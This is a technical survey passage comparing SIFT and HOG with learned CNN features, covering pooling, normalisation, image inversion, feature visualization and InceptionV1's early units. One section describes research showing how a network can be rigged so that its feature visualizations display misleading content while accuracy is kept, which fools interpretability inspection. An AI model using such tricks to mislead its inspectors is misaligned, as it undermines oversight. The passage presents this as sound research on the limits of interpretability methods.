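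InceptionV1 has ReLUs in place of squares. If a complex Gabor unit adds two phases and their negatives with equal weights, its input is

*A*(|cos φ| + |sin φ|)

which varies between *A* and 1.41*A* as the grating moves. This is less uniform than the energy but never falls to zero. A 3×3 max pooling step between the two layers adds further tolerance to position. The unit therefore approximates the energy model without computing it exactly.

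HOG's only filters are first derivatives, with no second phase, and it gets its tolerance to position from pooling. On a thin bright line, the gradient is zero in the middle and points in opposite directions on either side. Unsigned binning puts both gradients in the same bin, and the cell adds them up, so the total changes little as the line moves within the cell.

A more recent model of complex cells combines both methods. Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for integrated affine quasi quadrature models of complex cells*, uses Gaussian derivatives instead of Gabor functions. The model squares their responses, adds the squares for different orders of derivative, and integrates the result over a region. The different orders of derivative take the place of the two phases, and the integration resembles HOG's pooling into cells.

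### Pooling by sum and by maximum

The same research on complex cells inspired the pooling in Lowe's descriptor. He cites experiments by Edelman, Intrator and Poggio on recognising three-dimensional objects after a 20-degree rotation in depth. Recognition accuracy was 35% when gradients were compared at fixed positions and 94% with a complex-cell model that let gradients shift slightly. SIFT instead uses histograms to tolerate these shifts.

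The histograms in SIFT and HOG add up gradients, whereas max pooling in AlexNet keeps only the largest response. Suppose one cell contains a single edge with a response of 100, and another contains ten faint edges with responses of 10 each. The sum is 100 in both cells, but the maximum is 100 in the first and 10 in the second. Summing therefore can't distinguish a sharp outline from a faint texture of the same orientation. Taking the maximum separates these two but gives the same value for one faint edge as for ten.

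AlexNet's pooling windows overlap, as do the weighted cells of SIFT and HOG, but a response that leaves a max-pooling window stops contributing abruptly, whereas its weight in a SIFT or HOG cell fades gradually. The next convolution can partly make up for this, because it also sums responses over several positions and can learn smooth weights.

### Contrast normalisation

Designers in both traditions also chose to divide responses by the activity around them, and neuroscientists arrived at the same operation. In *Computational models of cortical visual processing*, Heeger, Simoncelli and Movshon model a simple cell in V1 in three steps: a weighted sum of the input, rectification, and division by the pooled activity of neighbouring cells. Since a cell's firing rate can't be negative, a pair of cells carries the positive and negative halves of each weighted sum, like two filters with opposite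 signs, each followed by a ReLU.

The division explains observations that a purely linear model cannot. Simple cells' responses level off at high contrast. The cells also respond only about half as strongly to their preferred grating when a second one crosses it at right angles, even though the second grating alone produces no response. In the model, the crossing grating activates neighbouring cells, which increases the divisor.

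AlexNet's first layer performs the same three kinds of operation in the same order, and Krizhevsky and colleagues described the normalisation as a form of lateral inhibition inspired by real neurons. But the effect differs from that in SIFT. Take a channel whose neighbours are all silent. As its response increases, the normalised value changes as follows:

| Response before normalisation | 10 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
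|---|---|---|---|---|
| After AlexNet's normalisation | 5.9 | 43.9 | 52.2 | 45.8 |

For weak responses, the constant 2 dominates the denominator, and the layer roughly divides by 1.7. For very strong ones, the exponent of 0.75 makes the denominator grow faster than the response, so the output falls. SIFT instead divides by the length of the vector, which gives the same result at every contrast.

Later networks dropped local response normalisation. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) compares the structure of three networks. AlexNet and the closely related VGG-M have local response normalisation after each of the first two convolutions, while the deeper and more powerful VGG16 has no normalisation layers. Accurate classification therefore does not require local response normalisation, but the comparison does not isolate its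 effect because VGG16 also differs in depth and filter size.

A network without normalisation can still handle changes in overall contrast. If all its biases are zero, doubling every input value doubles every response, since convolution, ReLU and max pooling all preserve that factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. Real networks have biases, and Mahendran and Vedaldi note that the first few layers are somewhat sensitive to scale because training tunes their biases to the usual range of pixel values. The argument also does not cover contrast that varies within an image, as in a photograph half in shadow. SIFT and HOG handle such variation by normalising locally.

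Batch normalisation, which became common after 2015, does not replace this local step. After training, it multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, so it cannot adapt to a shadow. The layer normalisation in ConvNeXt is closer to the classical operation because it uses values from the current image. At each position, it subtracts the mean of the channels and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike HOG, it does not use values from neighbouring positions.

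### Expressing HOG and learning it

The translation proves that a convolutional network can compute a close approximation to SIFT or HOG. It does not show that trained networks learn edge detectors, because the same architecture also allows other filters, including the random ones with which training begins. The filters a network learns depend on the data, the task and the course of training.

The first-layer kernels in Leutenegger's small CIFAR-10 network were the same size as the directional filters above, so the network could have represented those filters exactly, but backpropagation produced colour patches instead. Only inspecting the trained weights can show that training has found a classical construction, as inspection did for InceptionV1's complex Gabor units. A direct test for HOG would be to take a network with the same layers as the translation, train it from random weights to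 recognise objects, and compare its filters with Mahendran and Vedaldi's.

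## What can be reconstructed from each representation

Mahendran and Vedaldi implemented SIFT and HOG as neural networks so that they could work backwards from a descriptor to an image. This procedure, called inversion, tests what information about a photograph can be recovered from its representation alone. A detail that reappears in the reconstruction comes either from the representation or from the method's assumptions about what photographs look like, and an inversion is informative only where one can tell which.

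### Searching for an image that fits a code

Let Φ be the function that turns an image *x* into its representation, and let Φ₀ be the code, the representation of the photograph one wants to recover. Mahendran and Vedaldi look for the image that minimises

*E*(*x*) = ‖Φ(*x*) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ*R*(*x*)

The first term measures how far the candidate's code is from the target code. Dividing by the size of the target puts different representations on a similar scale. *R* is the image prior, a penalty on images that don't look like photographs, and λ sets its weight.

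The search starts from random noise and uses gradient descent. Training a network changes the weights while the images stay fixed. Inversion keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels, using backpropagation to find the derivative of *E* with respect to each one. (Feature visualization uses the same kind of search to make a single unit respond strongly.)

A row of three pixels with the values 10, 50 and 90 can be coded as the two differences between neighbours, 40 and 40. Without a prior or division by the size of the target, a search that starts from 0, 0, 0 with a step size of 0.1 moves to −8, 0, 8, then to −14.4, 0, 14.4, and eventually approaches −40, 0, 40, which has the right code. A search that starts from 100, 100, 100 ends at 60, 100, 140, which also has the right code. Both searches recover the contrast, but the brightness depends entirely on the starting point. A weak prior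 that penalises values far from zero would bring both searches to the same answer, about −40, 0, 40, but this is still not the original row.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's prior has two parts. The first sums the sixth powers of the pixel values, measured from their mean, and mainly penalises extreme values. The second sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. A rise from 0 to 100 adds 10,000 to the second sum in a single jump, but only 2,500 in four steps of 25. Without squaring, both add 100. Reconstructions made without squaring contained isolated spikes, which squaring removed, though it also softened the edges.

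### Rebuilding photographs from SIFT

The first reconstructions from SIFT keypoints used a collection of photographs as the prior. In *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors*, Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez (2011) were concerned about the privacy of people who might send an image-search service only the descriptors of their sensitive photographs, assuming that nobody could recover the pictures from them.

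For each keypoint, the reconstruction program receives the SIFT descriptor and the position, orientation and elliptical shape of the region it describes. The program finds the most similar descriptor among 6.8 million from 1,491 holiday photographs, copies the corresponding patch and warps it to fit the region. It pastes the largest patches first, so that smaller, more detailed ones end up on top, and adjusts each patch to match its surroundings. It fills the areas without keypoints by smooth interpolation.

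Even when the collection had no picture of the same scene, the reconstructions showed recognisable monuments, and cars were visible, though their make was not. Buildings and text came out better than people and plants. A photograph with only 63 regions came out poorly because most of its pixels lay outside those regions.

The colours came entirely from the collection, since SIFT descriptors contain no colour information. A black-and-white photograph came out in colour, and its dominant colour changed when the researchers used a different collection. If the collection included the photograph itself, the reconstruction was almost perfect apart from the interpolated areas. A photograph's descriptors do not depend on the collection, so this improvement came from the collection.

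### HOGgles and false detections

HOGgles, introduced in 2013, inverts HOG in a few seconds. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, describe the method and extend it to produce several images from one code. It is a form of sparse coding with two dictionaries, *U* for image patches and *V* for their HOG codes. The dictionaries are learned together from millions of patches so that the same coefficients α describe a patch and its code. To invert a code φ, the program finds the α that minimises

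‖*V*α − φ‖² + λ Σᵢ |αᵢ|

and outputs the image *U*α.

Vondrick and colleagues used HOGgles to study errors by the deformable part model, a detector that runs on HOG. In one photograph, the detector confidently reported a car in a patch of sea water. Inverting the patch's HOG code produced a picture that looked like a car. High-scoring false detections of people and chairs also looked convincing after inversion, although some of the original patches showed cherries or buses. The researchers concluded that more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not correct these errors, because the features were misleading.

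HOG can also reveal details that a viewer misses. In a photograph of a man in a dark room, inverting the HOG features showed a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him, because HOG's normalisation had amplified their faint gradients.

The conclusion about false detections depends partly on how much information HOGgles itself loses. Two HOG codes that a classifier could tell apart may produce similar pictures if the inversion blurs the difference. The researchers also asked people to act as the classifier. For each window that the detector had scored highly, 25 people judged the inverted HOG code. Their combined ranking was about as accurate as the detector's for cars, slightly better for chairs and slightly worse for people. Cats showed the most room for improvement. When participants saw the original chair patches, they were almost always right.

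This gap includes information lost in the inversion as well as in HOG, so it overstates how much HOG discards. The experiment still shows that the detector could have performed better on some categories with the same features.

The best inversion also depends on the measure of success. A simpler method, which averages the photographs that best match a HOG code, had the highest pixel correlation with the originals, at 0.67, compared with 0.64 for HOGgles. But when other participants had to choose the object's category from 20 options, they were right for 38% of the HOGgles images and 28% of the averaged ones. They were right for only 19% of the usual HOG diagrams, which draw the edge directions in each cell as strokes.

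### Errors in the code

Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the error of an inversion as the distance between the reconstruction's code and the original's code. They divided this by the average distance between the codes of two different photographs in a set of 100. An error of 100% therefore means that the reconstruction's code is as far from the original's as an unrelated photograph's code would be on average.

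| Representation | Inversion method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | HOGgles | 66.2% |
| HOG | Gradient descent | 28.1% |
| HOG with SIFT's orientation binning | Gradient descent | 10.7% |
| DSIFT | Gradient descent | 10.9% |

In their 2016 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi revised the method and divided the error by the size of the target code instead. The four errors became 60.1%, 36.6%, 11.6% and 9.4%, so gradient descent still matched HOG codes better than HOGgles did, and it still had the most difficulty matching HOG with its usual binning.

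These errors do not measure how much information a representation has lost, because the original photograph has zero error under every representation, however little the code contains. In the three-pixel example, the search also reached zero error with an image of the wrong brightness. A positive error means the search failed to find a matching image or the prior pulled it away from one.

HOG's high error may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of optimizing with its usual binning. Rotating a gradient slightly within a bin leaves the histogram unchanged, so the derivative is of little use to gradient descent in finding the right angle. With SIFT's binning, the entries change smoothly with the angle and retain more information about it. Both effects may contribute to the drop in error from 28.1% to 10.7%.

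DSIFT and the modified HOG had nearly equal errors, but the DSIFT reconstructions were much more detailed. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the difference to HOG's stronger normalisation, which they think discards more of the image.

For AlexNet, the reconstruction with the lowest error was among the least faithful to the photograph. The error was 10.0% for the first convolutional layer, 13.3% for the fourth and 8.5% for the last fully connected layer, fc8, which has one output per class. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were recognisable copies of the photograph that became blurrier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers were collections of similar parts. The reconstruction of a flamingo, for example, had several copies of the bird or its parts in different places and at different sizes.

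Weakening the prior lowered the error for fc8 to 5.3%, but the resulting images barely resembled photographs. Stronger priors produce clearer images but a worse match. The researchers chose the strength for each layer partly by eye, so small differences in error between layers mean little.

### Training a network to invert another

A different approach is to train a separate network to reconstruct photographs from their codes. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) did this for AlexNet's layers and three designed descriptors: HOG, SIFT and local binary patterns (LBP). LBP records which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than it is. Each inversion network learned from ImageNet photographs to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original pixels.

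A network trained to reconstruct photographs from their codes by minimizing squared error learns to output the average of all the photographs that could have produced a code, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose a pixel is 0 in half of these photographs and 100 in the other half. Guessing 0 gives an average squared error of 5,000, while guessing 50 gives 2,500. Properties that the code does not determine therefore come out blurred or grey, unless the rest of the image makes one value much more likely. The averaged image may also have a different code from the original photograph.

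Dosovitskiy and Brox measured reconstruction error in pixels, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between two photographs in their test set. On HOG, HOGgles had an error of 0.61, Mahendran and Vedaldi's search 0.63 and the trained network 0.24. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had no advantage over HOGgles on this measure, although it had less than half the error when comparing codes. The trained network's much lower error is expected, since it was trained to minimise this error.

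Trained networks reconstructed images with an error of 0.28 from SIFT and 0.38 from LBP. These errors alone can't rank the descriptors, because LBP used 16-pixel cells and HOG used 8-pixel cells, while SIFT described separate keypoints. The network produced a natural-looking, slightly blurred image from about 3,000 SIFT keypoints.

The researchers converted the photographs to greyscale before computing the descriptors, yet the networks often coloured grass, trees and sky correctly. The networks also made dark regions dark, although HOG normalises away absolute brightness. To test whether the descriptors kept any brightness information, the researchers multiplied the input image by 10 or 0.1. The reconstruction hardly changed, so the brightness came from the networks' prior. They could infer it from the surrounding gradients and the objects.

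Changing a red apple to green or blue in the input image changed its colour in the reconstruction from fc8, AlexNet's final layer, so the fc8 code did contain the colour. Keeping only the five largest fc8 values damaged the reconstruction more than removing those five did, so most of the information about the image was in the small values that fc8 gives to unlikely classes.

### Position, colour and detail

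Mahendran and Vedaldi's search did not recover an image's original colours and positions from AlexNet's fully connected layers, but Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained network recovered the colours and the rough placement of objects. The likely reason is that the search accepts any image whose code is close enough to the original's. If colour and position have only a small effect on the code, getting them wrong adds little to the error. Training a network on pixel error, by contrast, rewards it for using even small differences in the code.

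Taking the pictures from both methods together, the representations compare as follows.

| Representation | Position | Colour | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG | Edges to within about a cell | None | Outlines and coarse texture |
| DSIFT | Edges to within about a cell | None | Finer than HOG |
| AlexNet, first two convolutional layers | Almost exact | Yes | Nearly everything |
| AlexNet, last three convolutional layers | Good | Yes | Increasingly blurred |
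| AlexNet, fc6 and fc7 | Approximate | Yes | Object parts |
| AlexNet, fc8 | Rough, for large objects | Yes | Very little |

Code size does not explain these differences. HOG uses 32 × 32 × 31 = 31,744 numbers for a 256×256 image. After pooling, AlexNet's last convolutional layer has only 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216, but it retains the colours.

The increasing blur in reconstructions from the ordinary AlexNet comes mainly from training it for classification. When Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained AlexNet's weights together with the inversion network to reconstruct images, they recovered the images almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. The early loss is partly due to AlexNet's design, because the first layer skips most positions and then pools, and even the jointly trained system could not recover all the detail from that layer's output. In HOG and SIFT, all of the loss comes from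 choices people made in advance.

In the fully connected layer fc6, which units are active matters more than how strongly they respond. Setting all nonzero responses to the same value hardly changed the reconstruction, while removing half the responses at random made it clearly worse. SIFT and HOG, by contrast, depend on the relative sizes of their histogram entries.

AlexNet's first layers contain nearly all the information in HOG, since one can reconstruct the photograph from them and compute HOG from the result. HOG doesn't contain all the information in those layers because it has no colour. This is little evidence that AlexNet rediscovered HOG, because a copy of the original pixels would also contain everything in HOG. HOG has more precise edge positions than AlexNet's last layer, fc8, but fc8 has colour, so neither contains all the information in the other.

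### Different images with the same code

Many images can share a HOG code because a histogram does not record where each gradient lies within its cell. Vondrick and colleagues used an extension of HOGgles to reconstruct several images from the HOG code of one photograph of a man. His head and the vertical edges behind him shifted slightly from one image to the next.

Two images can differ much more and still have the same HOG code. In *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor* (2011), Tatu, Lauze and colleagues altered one photograph until it had the HOG code of another but still looked like the original. Mahendran and Vedaldi cite this as a result about SIFT, but Tatu and colleagues state it for HOG. The method worked when the patches described by HOG barely overlapped and became less successful as the overlap increased.

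More overlap between patches leaves less freedom to change the image without changing its histograms. An 8×8 patch has 64 pixels, and a histogram of nine directions places only nine conditions on them. If neighbouring patches start 4 pixels apart instead of 8, there are four times as many patches, so there are 36 conditions for every 64 pixels. At a spacing of 2 pixels, there are 144. These counts are only a rough guide because the conditions are nonlinear and partly redundant.

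Networks have a related weakness. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that an imperceptible change to a photograph can make a network assign it to a different class. This is the reverse of Tatu's experiment, in which two very different images have the same code. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions with a weak prior are closer to Tatu's result, since they match AlexNet's code without looking like photographs.

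Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that these results do not contradict successful inversion, because such examples need carefully structured fine noise that is very unlikely in natural images. An inversion with a good prior therefore shows which natural photographs fit a code, but does not rule out other images. This matters little for ordinary photographs, but a great deal if someone may have altered the image to deceive the system.

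### Recent vision models

In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) support the main findings about AlexNet and add evidence about the effect of training. They added noise to the codes of 64 photographs before inverting them. They used VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG16, and two vision transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly combine information from all of them.

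The researchers measured differences by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation. In VGG19's lower and middle layers, they could move a code to a distance of 0.7 from the original (a correlation of only 0.3) and still recover an image within 0.1 of the original photograph. The lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP showed similar tolerance, but recovery was less reliable in deeper layers. Codes that are far apart can therefore produce almost identical images. The opposite occurred in AlexNet's fc8, where a small distance between codes corresponded to a large difference between images.

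Onoo and colleagues used an untrained network as their prior, which generated the candidate image and favoured natural-looking structure. Such a prior could remove noise by itself, so they repeated the test with noise added directly to the pixels. The method tolerated much less disturbance there than in VGG19's middle layers, which suggests that redundancy in the network's code contributes to the recovery. But when the original images were random noise instead of photographs, the method tolerated no disturbance in any layer. This failure could be due to the network, the prior or both.

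*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compares two families of transformers, SigLIP and SigLIP2, using networks trained to reconstruct images from their features. SigLIP is trained only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 is also trained to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images and give consistent outputs for different views of an image. Reconstructions from SigLIP2's final features were better at all four image sizes tested.

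The result fits the AlexNet experiment in which training for reconstruction preserved more detail. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because SigLIP2's training also included captions in more languages. The researchers judged each reconstruction by its similarity to the original, as measured by CLIP and another version of SigLIP2. Both gave the same ranking, but neither measures pixel accuracy directly.

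Unlike AlexNet's last layers, these models' final features do not need to compress the image. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, and so do the final features (14 × 14 × 768). The reconstructions were still imperfect, so equal size does not guarantee that all the information survives. Larger images, which have proportionally more feature values, gave better reconstructions.

Allakhverdov and colleagues also tested whether SigLIP2's features contain colour information. They took 1,024 photographs, made copies with red and blue swapped, and fitted a single matrix that converts the features of one version into those of the other. When they applied the matrix to the features of new photographs, the inversion network produced images with red and blue swapped. The network had not been trained on swapped images, so its prior alone cannot explain the change. HOG codes computed from greyscale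 photographs contain no colour information, so no matrix could swap colours in them.

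## What the early layers of InceptionV1 respond to

Inversion shows what a whole layer retains about an image, but comparing learned features with designed ones also requires knowing what single units respond to. Researchers can display first-layer weights as pictures, but a later filter has separate weights for dozens of channels, and displaying them as an image reveals little. Researchers therefore study later units mainly through the images that activate them.

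### Strongest examples and deconvolution

The simplest way to find what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and collect the patches that activate it most strongly. These patches show what activates the unit in practice, but each contains several things. If they all show a bird on a lawn, the unit could be responding to the bird or to the grass.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, reduced this ambiguity with deconvolution, which traces a response back to the pixels that caused it. They ran a photograph through a network much like AlexNet, kept a single response in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero. Three steps then take the signal down through each layer:

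1. Unpooling approximately reverses max pooling. On the way up, the program records where the maximum was in each window. If a window contained 0, 5, 2 and 1, the program later puts the reconstructed value in the second position and zeros in the other three.
2. A ReLU removes negative values, since the original responses had none.
3. The layer's own filters, flipped horizontally and vertically, convert the maps into those of the layer below.

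The result is an image of the parts of the patch that contributed to the response. Units in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer units responded to textures such as mesh, and fourth-layer units to more specific things, such as dog faces and birds' legs. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine patches that produced the strongest responses seemed to have little in common, but the deconvolved images all showed grass in the background.

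Deconvolution also revealed artefacts in AlexNet's second layer, which Zeiler and Fergus traced to the first layer applying its filters only every 4 pixels. They halved this spacing and reduced the filters from 11 pixels wide to 7, which made the network more accurate. However, a deconvolved image explains only one response to one photograph, because the recorded positions come from that photograph.

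### Feature visualization

Feature visualization creates an image from scratch. Like inversion, it starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step, but it looks for the image *x* that maximises

*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

Here *a*(*x*) is the response of the chosen unit and *R* penalises images that look unnatural. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* (2017) maximise a unit's response over all positions, but the same method works for a single position or a class score.

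A first-layer filter *w* responds to an image patch *x* with the weighted sum *w* · *x*. Among patches with the same sum of squares, this is largest when *x* is a positive multiple of *w*, so the patch that produces the strongest response is the filter itself, up to scale. Deeper units have no such formula, so finding the images they respond to most strongly requires a search.

Without a penalty, the search ends in fine, noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. Strided convolutions and pooling seem to be partly responsible, because they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* describes three families of remedies:

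- Frequency penalties favour smooth images, either through a term in *R* or by blurring the image at each step. They also suppress genuine edges.
- Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or resizing the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a model trained on photographs considers plausible. The pictures are the most realistic, but a viewer can't easily tell which parts come from the unit and which from the prior.

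A single picture may also show only one of several things that activate a unit. To find others, the program can optimise several images together and penalise similarity between them. For each image it computes a matrix with the entries

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *a*ᵢ(*p*) *a*ⱼ(*p*)

where *a*ᵢ(*p*) is the response of channel *i* at position *p*. The matrix records which channels respond together, and the penalty is the cosine similarity between the matrices of each pair of images. Because the sum runs over all positions, moving the same texture around the image hardly counts as a difference.

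For example, the ordinary visualization of one unit in mixed4a, the layer after the five in the inventory below, contained eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. The photographs that most strongly activated the unit were consistent with this. One showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

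### Tests of feature visualization

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations display anything. Suppose that unit *F* responds to feathers and unit *D* to doughnuts. The researchers trained a small classifier *E* that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, then built a unit that computes, in effect,

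*A* = max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

with a large constant *k*, say 100. On a photograph of feathers with *F* = 8 and *D* = 1, the first term is max(0, −99) = 0 and the second is 8, so *A* behaves like *F*. During feature visualization *E* is 0, the second term vanishes and *A* equals *D*. The search therefore produces a doughnut for a unit that responds only to feathers in photographs. Rewiring the whole last layer of InceptionV1 in this way lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

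A second trick, which needed no classifier, relied on synthetic images usually activating units much more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change.

Because the networks people ordinarily study are not rigged, Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They generated synthetic images for the output units of different classes and compared the activity these images caused in each layer with the activity caused by photographs. In the first two-thirds of the network, the activity for a class's synthetic images differed from the activity for its photographs about as much as the activity for photographs of other classes did. The researchers concluded that the synthetic images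 do not explain how the network processes photographs. The test is less informative about early units because it used only images made for the last layer, which the researchers acknowledge may differ from photographs in their low-level features.

The mathematical argument by Geirhos and colleagues applies to every layer. A visualization finds the input with the highest response, and sometimes the one with the lowest, but these two points give little information about the rest of the function. For example, *x*¹⁰ and *x*^0.1 both rise from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, but at *x* = 0.5 the first is about 0.001 and the second is about 0.93. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, even for a function known to be a neural network, knowing the two extreme points doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new input's response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. The pictures may still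 be useful for typical units.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well synthetic feature visualizations help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw reference images for a unit in InceptionV1 and chose which of two photographs would activate it more strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs, where chance was 50%. Their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on units chosen for their clear visualizations.

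The synthetic images are therefore informative, but less so than photographs, which are a simple alternative. The comparison somewhat favours photographs, because participants also had to choose between two photographs, taken from those that produced the highest and lowest responses. A participant could match objects or backgrounds without knowing which part of them mattered to the unit.

The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Everything in them that differs from the initial noise is there because it increased the response. The doughnut circuit shows a gap in this argument, because doughnuts activate the rigged unit in synthetic images but not in photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven kinds of evidence, including visualizations, the photographs that activate a unit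 most strongly, artificial test images, the weights from earlier units and the way later units use the feature. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

The most direct recent test of synthetic images comes from neuroscience. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to predict how cells in the visual cortex of mice respond to photographs. For each cell, they then synthesised 20 images that differed as much as possible but should all produce at least 85% of the maximum response. Shown to the same mice, these images produced on average 75% of the response to the single best image, so they predicted the behaviour of real cells fairly well. Only 0.006% of 41 million patches from photographs reached the 85% level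 in the model, so the synthetic images represent rare conditions.

Newer methods for artificial networks search over verbal descriptions instead of optimising pixels. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a description of what activates a unit, an image generator generates five pictures of it, and the unit's average response guides the next proposal. After ten rounds, the description of one unit had changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". The main experiments cover deep layers, where units often correspond to things that have names, whereas many early units respond to patterns that ordinary language has no word for.

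### An inventory of 1,056 units

In 2020 Olah's group used visualizations, photographs and weights to sort every unit in InceptionV1's first five layers into families. The table lists the main families and their closest classical counterparts.

| Layer | Units | Main families | Nearest classical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrasts | Gabor filter bank |
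| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabor units, low-frequency patterns, colour contrasts | Energy model, unsigned gradients in HOG |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, corners, tiny curves, textures | Ridge and corner detectors, texture filters |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, black-and-white detectors, high-low frequency detectors | Shape detectors for some, none for others |
| mixed3b | 480 | Boundaries, complex curved shapes, fur, early heads | Boundary detectors that combine several cues, none for fur or heads |

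About a quarter of the units in conv2d2 are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one long line than to the parallel stripes of a Gabor pattern. Designers of hand-engineered features used second-derivative filters to detect lines. Like the other simple shape detectors in this layer, the learned units also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their pattern, such as a small curve that touches the line.

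Corner detectors also appear in conv2d2. The classical Harris detector adds up products of gradients in a small window and detects a corner if brightness changes strongly in two directions. SIFT uses the same idea to reject points on straight edges. The Harris detector's output does not depend on which way the corner points, whereas the network requires different weights for a corner in a different orientation because it builds its simple shapes from oriented segments in particular arrangements.

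Several texture families in conv2d2 closely resemble features used in classical texture analysis with Gabor filters. Some units respond to fine textures, others to coarse ones or to crossed hatching. Colour centre-surround units respond to one colour in the middle and a different one around it. SIFT's difference of Gaussians makes a similar comparison for brightness. A few units respond to different textures on the two sides of their receptive field.

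Small circle detectors in mixed3a combine early curve detectors with the single, cruder circle detector in conv2d2. In the Hough transform, a classical method for finding circles, each edge point votes for the centres of circles that could pass through it. For a fixed radius, the vote count at a centre is the sum of edge evidence around a ring, which is roughly what a circle unit's weights compute. Triangle detectors in the same layer combine lines, but later units seem to use them mostly as general detectors of several edges at once.

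Black-and-white detectors have a simple circuit but no standard counterpart among classical recognition features. Nearly all of their large weights are negative and come from units that detect colour. Roughly, such a unit computes

max(0, *b* − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ)

where the *c*ᵢ are the responses of colour units, the *w*ᵢ are positive and *b* stands for whatever activates the unit when colour is absent. Any strong colour pushes the result to zero. A programmer could detect the absence of colour more easily by subtracting the smallest of a pixel's red, green and blue values from the largest, which gives zero for every grey. The feature may help classification because some ImageNet categories contain more greyscale photographs than others.

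By mixed3b, some features depend heavily on what the network was trained to recognise. Oriented fur detectors, for example, respond to places where fur forms a parting, like hair on a head. They combine simpler fur detectors from mixed3a, with weights arranged so that the strands converge. This feature is useful to ImageNet classifiers because the dataset has more than a hundred breeds of dog. Someone designing a general descriptor would have had little reason to include it.

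### High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen units in mixed3a respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes them as features the researchers had not expected to find. Typical photographs that activate them show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head or the metal lattice of a microphone. The units can also respond where there is no object boundary, such as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen.

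To test this description, the researchers generated artificial images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other. They rotated the dividing line and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered all 360 degrees. The full circle is necessary because rotating the image by 180 degrees swaps the fine and coarse sides.

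The weights suggest that the network builds this family by arranging unoriented detectors of fine and coarse texture differently for each direction, rather than by combining earlier units that already detect oriented texture boundaries. The strongest inputs from conv2d2 form two groups, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, and the same two groups supply all fifteen units.

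The researchers confirmed the grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the weight from input channel *c* at position *p* to unit *u* as

*W*(*c*, *p*, *u*) ≈ *h*(*c*) *s*ₕ(*p*, *u*) + *l*(*c*) *s*ₗ(*p*, *u*)

The numbers *h*(*c*) and *l*(*c*) cannot be negative and define two mixtures of channels, while the spatial weights *s*ₕ and *s*ₗ can have either sign. When the researchers tested the two mixtures on artificial textures, one responded to high frequencies and the other to low, mostly regardless of orientation. The spatial weights were nearly mirror images, so wherever high frequencies excite a unit, low frequencies inhibit it.

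If *H*(*p*) and *L*(*p*) are the responses of the two mixtures, each detector therefore computes approximately

max(0, Σₚ *s*(*p*) [*H*(*p*) − *L*(*p*)])

Suppose *s* is +1 on the left and −1 on the right, with one position on each side. Sharp feathers on the left give *H* = 5 and *L* = 1, a difference of 4. A blurred background on the right gives *H* = 1 and *L* = 4, a difference of −3. The unit's response is 4 − (−3) = 7. If the feathers and background swap sides, the sum is −7, which the ReLU turns into 0. If feathers fill both sides, the differences cancel and the response is also 0.

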